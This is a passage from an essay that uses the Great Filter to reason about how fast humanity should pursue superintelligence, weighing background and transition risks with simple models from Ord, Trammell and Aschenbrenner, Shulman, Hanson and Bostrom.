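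The 80 per cent chance is also hard to reconcile with the filter. Suppose every civilisation at our stage could launch a superintelligence within 20 years at a risk of 20 per cent. About half would survive long enough to try, and 40 per cent of all civilisations would succeed, far more than the one in a thousand that the filter allows. So in nearly all civilisations, either superintelligence comes too late to help or launching it is much more dangerous than we assumed. *The Great Filter is early, or AI is hard* makes this argument. A late filter should therefore make us doubt the low launch risk that made haste attractive.

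### A transition that nearly everyone fails

Now suppose that the background risk is only 0.1 per cent a year, but that attempting the transition destroys 999 civilisations in a thousand. To act as the filter, the attempt would also have to destroy the machines, for instance in a war fought with AI, because a superintelligence that outlived its makers would probably expand.

Hurrying gains very little here. An immediate launch has a 0.1 per cent chance of success, and each year of waiting reduces that chance by only a thousandth. Even very slow research would be worth waiting for. If it reduced the transition risk by just 0.1 per cent a year, under the rule we would wait about 690 years, until the risk had fallen to 50 per cent. Our overall chance of success would then be 25 per cent.

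If research couldn't reduce the risk at all, Binder's rule would perversely favour launching immediately, because waiting could only lower our chance of eventual success and the rule gives no value to the time before a launch. With a background risk of 0.1 per cent a year, humanity could expect to live for about another thousand years without a superintelligence, which most people would surely prefer to near-certain death now. Even under the rule, abstaining would be better if we could bring the background risk close to zero or find a safer way to the stars.

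### Ten coin tosses

The danger could also come from invention. Suppose a civilisation has to pass through ten dangerous technologies and has an even chance of surviving each. Its chance of surviving all ten is (1/2)^10, or 1 in 1,024. That chance is the same whether the technologies arrive every 20 years, over two centuries, or every ten years, over one.

Going faster would at least bring the benefits of new technology sooner. Ord (2024) asks in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* whether that would be valuable. He imagines a burst of progress in every field, including medicine and morality, that leaves humanity permanently a year ahead of where it would have been.

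If humanity will end on a fixed date, for example because of an asteroid, a burst that moves progress forward by a year is a clear gain. We skip a year at today's quality of life and get an extra year at the final quality, which could be much higher. But if some invention will kill us soon after we discover it, the end also comes a year earlier, so we live through the same history with one year missing. Ord compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps getting better.

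Ord doesn't claim to know which ending is more likely, and he says he isn't arguing against progress. He also suggests how its supporters might reply. If the final years would be ten times as good as the present ones, a 10 per cent chance of a fixed end is enough to justify the burst. The burst would gain the value of nine present years (ten minus one) if the end is fixed and lose the value of one if the end comes sooner, so the expected gain (0.1 × 9) equals the expected loss (0.9 × 1).

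A late filter weakens this reply. Natural disasters are poor filter candidates, so our end would more probably depend on our own technology. It would probably also come before life became ten times better. If the final years were only twice as good as today's, the reply would hold only if the chance of a fixed end were at least 50 per cent.

Ord sees more promise in speeding up some kinds of progress relative to others. Better institutions might lengthen humanity's future, whereas nuclear weapons and climate change became possible only through scientific and economic progress. If speeding up all progress were bad but speeding up some of it were good, we might even want to delay the rest.

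### A danger we could outrun

Ord mentions a third possibility, that each level of technology carries its own yearly risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) build an economic model of this in *Existential Risk and Growth*. We pass through each level once, so faster progress means fewer years at each. If the yearly risk falls towards zero fast enough on our present course, speeding up lowers the total danger. If it doesn't, catastrophe is certain on that course. A temporary burst of speed can't change this, but a permanent increase sometimes can, because the risk may then fall fast enough to leave some chance of survival. Stopping is the worst choice in the long run, because the present yearly risk then lasts for ever.

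Trammell and Aschenbrenner then extend the model to dangers that come from introducing technologies. They let the yearly risk vary with the speed of progress s as s^ζ, where ζ measures how strongly speed itself creates danger. At speed s, a given stretch of technology takes 1/s as long to cross, so the total danger varies as

s^ζ × 1/s = s^(ζ−1)

This is what doubling the speed would do if a civilisation started with a one in a thousand chance of survival and its safety policy stayed the same:

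| Source of the danger | ζ | Total danger at double speed | Chance of survival at double speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living with the technologies | 0 | Half | 1 in 32 |
| Introducing each technology | 1 | Unchanged | 1 in 1,000 |
| Introducing many at once | 2 | Double | 1 in a million |

The ten coin tosses belong in the middle row, and so does the "Russian roulette" model that the economist Charles Jones published in 2016. The only way to avoid such dangers is to stop before the next toss.

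A real civilisation probably faces a mixture. In a later version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the speed of progress that minimises risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), that speed can have an upper limit if danger rises more than proportionally with the rate of experiments.

A simple version shows where the best speed lies. Suppose that, over some stretch of technology, our present speed exposes us to an amount of danger *a* from living with technologies and *b* from introducing them, and that ζ is 2 for the second kind. At s times the present speed, the total is

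a/s + bs, which is lowest when s = √(a/b)

We should double our speed if *a* is four times *b*, and halve it if *b* is four times *a*. 2PM, a business newsletter, concludes from the paper that only speed can reduce our exposure to danger, but this is true only while we are below the best speed. We can't tell from a late filter alone whether we are, because either kind of danger could be the one that kills nearly everyone.

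### Growing rich enough to be careful

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also explain why the risk might eventually fall. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and their lives become more valuable, so they give up more consumption for safety. The yearly risk would then rise at first and fall later, like pollution in some countries as they grew richer. Economists call this pattern a Kuznets curve.

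In their example, the risk is about 0.1 per cent a year today and starts to fall in about 25 years. Humanity has a 65 per cent chance of never suffering a self-inflicted catastrophe. A sudden ten-year leap in technology would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. Aschenbrenner, in *The Risks of Stagnation*, puts this more boldly: "it is stagnation that is risky and it is growth that leads to safety."

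A gain of 0.7 points is small, and the example describes a world without a late filter. If most civilisations became this rich and careful, roughly two thirds would survive, and many of those would presumably expand. So if the filter is late, this route to safety must nearly always fail. The more likely we think a late filter is, the less we can rely on the model's main reason for speeding up.

Rivalry between countries could make the model in Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* fail. In a 2019 discussion of an early version, Carl Shulman objected that fear of conquest can drive countries to develop dangerous technology however rich they are. The model assumes a planner who weighs consumption against safety for everyone, but competing states have no such planner.

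Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that bad policy could reduce or reverse the benefit of speed. They also give an example in which safety measures improve with the passage of time and not with technological progress. Speeding up technology can then make a danger that some civilisations would have survived fatal to all of them. This could apply to superintelligence if safety researchers need years of experience that faster computers can't replace.

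The model is also about progress in every field at once. *AI acceleration*, an essay on Substack, uses it to suggest that faster AI may be safer, but Trammell and Aschenbrenner say their result doesn't tell us what happens if we speed up some technologies and not others. A rush to superintelligence would do that. They note that supporting vaccines while discouraging the engineering of diseases may well reduce the risk of pandemics more than changing the speed of all research.

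Others draw the opposite lesson from the same economics. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) argues that if richer societies increasingly choose safety over growth, safety probably deserves more weight than acceleration, all else equal.

### Shulman's objection

Shulman had raised a more general difficulty in a 2012 post on Overcoming Bias. He begins with a story that the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper used. A man meets Death in Damascus, and Death says he is coming for him tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him the next day. Death had known they would meet there because his forecast took the man's flight into account.

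If the filter is ahead of us, other civilisations will have tried to save themselves too, and the silence we observe already reflects their attempts. If we find a plan attractive, many of them probably did as well, and almost all of them failed. Our adopting a plan is therefore evidence that it doesn't work.

We can put a number on this. Suppose a share *a* of civilisations at our stage adopts a plan, and a share *w* of those succeed. Those successes alone make up a share *aw* of all civilisations, which can't exceed the overall success rate. If one civilisation in a thousand succeeds, the limits are:

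| Share of civilisations that adopt the plan | Highest possible success rate of the plan |
|---|---|
| All | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | No limit |

Rushing to build superintelligence probably belongs near the top of this table. Any civilisation that noticed a high background risk could do the calculation that favoured haste, and rivalry among its members would also push them to hurry. If most civilisations hurry, hurrying works at most about once in several hundred attempts, however good the reasons for it look.

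Knowing about the filter doesn't make us special either, since any civilisation with telescopes and a theory of evolution could work out that the apparent absence of other civilisations needs explaining. Shulman therefore thinks that knowing about the filter would not be enough to escape it.

The objection limits how often a common plan can succeed, but as Shulman himself points out, such a plan can still be worth adopting. If it raised our chance of success from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, that would be a tenfold improvement, even though we would still almost certainly fail.

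The objection does not favour waiting as such either, because if most civilisations were patient, patience would have failed too. Its force against a plan depends on how many civilisations carried the plan out, not how many wanted to. If many hoped for a worldwide agreement to delay superintelligence but only a few achieved one, we could learn little about such agreements from the failure of the rest. Haste needs no agreement, so it is probably more common, and the objection counts somewhat more against it. But patience might be more common among species that cooperate more easily than ours, and we have no evidence about how other civilisations behave.

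The comparison with Death is also imperfect, because Death knows where the man will go, whereas a filter doesn't react to our choice. If we did something that hardly any other civilisation had done, the failures of the others would be weak evidence against it. But other civilisations could also have worked out the same table and looked for something unusual to do.

*"Cheating Death in Damascus" Solution to the Fermi Paradox* suggests that a civilisation could escape the filter by choosing its strategy at random. Suppose only one of a thousand possible plans works, and it isn't the one that looks best. No civilisation survives if they all pick the best-looking plan, but one in a thousand does if they all choose at random. If the best-looking plan is the one that works, however, choosing at random turns certain success into almost certain failure. The post notes that random choices by everyone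 could explain the silence, and proposes that civilisations also decide at random whether to randomise.

Some plans would be visible from far away, so we can check whether they are rare. For example, few nearby civilisations seem to be broadcasting powerful radio signals across the Galaxy, although our searches are too incomplete to be sure. But we would still need a reason to think a rare plan would work. Broadcasting our history wouldn't obviously protect us, though a transmitter that switched itself on after our extinction might warn somebody else.

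Shulman allows that a plan could overcome his objection if it was possible only because of a bizarre fluke. For example, a civilisation with a second habitable planet next door might have an option that almost no others had. If the filter is late and we have no such advantage, the fact that a plan seems obvious should be our main reason to distrust it.

### Caution, refuges and slower growth

Hanson argued for caution in 1998. If we can't find enough improbable steps in our past, he wrote, we should take dangers such as nuclear war and ecological collapse especially seriously, because at least one of them must be much more likely than it looks. He suggested protecting ecosystems, perhaps even if that substantially slowed economic growth, and taking special care with physics experiments that might destroy the world. He also wanted to give much higher priority to projects like Biosphere 2,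 a sealed habitat in Arizona, which might allow some people to survive a great disaster.

This advice was conditional. Hanson thought most of the filter probably lay in the evolution of life and intelligence, and he recommended more research to find out whether such sacrifices were needed.

Hanson's willingness to slow growth conflicts only partly with Trammell and Aschenbrenner's position. In their model, too, rich societies give up consumption for safety, and both writers stress that the model is no argument against regulating dangerous technologies. They object to slowing progress in general, while Hanson proposes paying for particular protections even if that slows growth.

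Refuges would also affect when we should launch a superintelligence. If they cut the background risk in the first example from 3.5 to about 1.7 per cent a year, the acceptable transition risk would fall from 26 to 15 per cent, which would justify waiting longer for a safer system. However, a refuge helps only in disasters that leave somewhere to hide and a habitable world to return to. It would protect people from many diseases and wars, but probably not from a superintelligence that tried to kill them.

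Hanson hoped that knowing about a late filter might at least help us improve our chances. Shulman's objection applies to this hope too, since refuges are an obvious idea. They may be more promising than that suggests if most civilisations, like ours, think of them but do not pay for them.

### Superintelligence as a shield

The strongest case for haste is about the order in which dangerous technologies arrive. Bostrom made it in 2002, when many futurists feared tiny self-replicating machines that could consume the living world. He argued that we will have to face the dangers of superintelligence at some point anyway. If superintelligence comes first, it can help us build defences against the replicating machines, whereas having those machines first will do little to make superintelligence safer.

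Suppose that a new weapon has a 30 per cent chance of destroying humanity and that creating superintelligence has a 20 per cent chance. If the weapon comes first, our chance of surviving both is 0.7 × 0.8, or 56 per cent. If superintelligence comes first, and its success would protect us completely from the weapon, our chance is 80 per cent. If superintelligence is one of the ten coin tosses, and its success would protect us from all later ones, moving it from last place to first raises our chance from 1 in 1,024 to one half.

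The objection that speed makes no difference when each invention carries its own risk does not defeat this argument, because the argument depends on changing the order of the inventions. But it assumes that superintelligence is equally dangerous whenever it arrives. In the example with one weapon, if hurrying raised the transition risk from 20 to more than 44 per cent, it would be safer to face the weapon first.

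It also depends on a reliable forecast of the other danger. In 1999, Eliezer Yudkowsky expected a catastrophe from nanotechnology between 2003 and 2015 and gave humanity at most a 30 per cent chance of surviving. He wrote that he didn't mind whether the singularity came now or in ten thousand years, except that a longer wait gave humanity more time to wipe itself out. He therefore wanted to build a friendly superintelligence, one that shared human interests, as soon as possible.

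Yudkowsky's 70 per cent chance of extinction, spread over the sixteen years to 2015, is a background risk of about 7.5 per cent a year. With γ at 10 per cent, the timing rule would have justified launching a superintelligence with a 43 per cent chance of killing everyone. The catastrophe never came, so launching would have been a terrible mistake. Yudkowsky later became one of the best-known opponents of building superintelligence. One failed forecast about one technology doesn't show that every such warning is false, but anyone who wants to hurry superintelligence for protection should have much better evidence of the danger than he had.

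A friendly superintelligence, meaning one that reliably protected us, would be worth having early, but learning how to build one takes time. Meanwhile, systems that fall short of this might make weapons easier to develop, so racing to build a friendly one could expose us to danger sooner.

A late filter makes this plan look worse still, because civilisations with such a protector would probably expand visibly, and we see none.

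### If the filter is behind us

If the filter is early, the empty sky gives us no reason to expect a high background risk. Hardly any civilisations reached our stage, so there are no failed ones whose fate we should fear. Shulman's limit doesn't apply either, because hardly any others have tried our plans.

A filter behind us wouldn't make us safe. Centauri Dreams (2013) reports Bostrom's view that if life is a fluke, we have already beaten the odds, but our future is undetermined. Even if complex cells arose through a one in a trillion accident, we could still die in a war next year.

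An early filter also means we have fewer rivals, so we would lose a little less territory by starting late. But if we destroyed ourselves, others would be less likely to fill the galaxies we could have reached, which matters a great deal on the impersonal view.

Someone who thinks a late filter more likely may still have reason to plan for an early one. In the earlier example, with a background risk of 0.1 per cent a year, waiting 30 years raised our chance of success by 16 percentage points, from 80 to 96 per cent. If the filter is late and only one civilisation in a thousand succeeds, a plan that nearly everyone adopts can add at most about 0.1 percentage points. So if we care mainly about lasting success and have no unusual plan, we should plan for an early filter unless a late one is at least 160 times as likely. The self-indication assumption can produce odds that high, but most people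 who reject it would need other strong evidence to reach them.

On the person-affecting view, the extra decades people might live before a late filter struck would also count, which could change the result of the comparison.

If we plan for an early filter, we have to estimate the background risk and the transition risk directly, by studying weapons, diseases, governments and AI systems.
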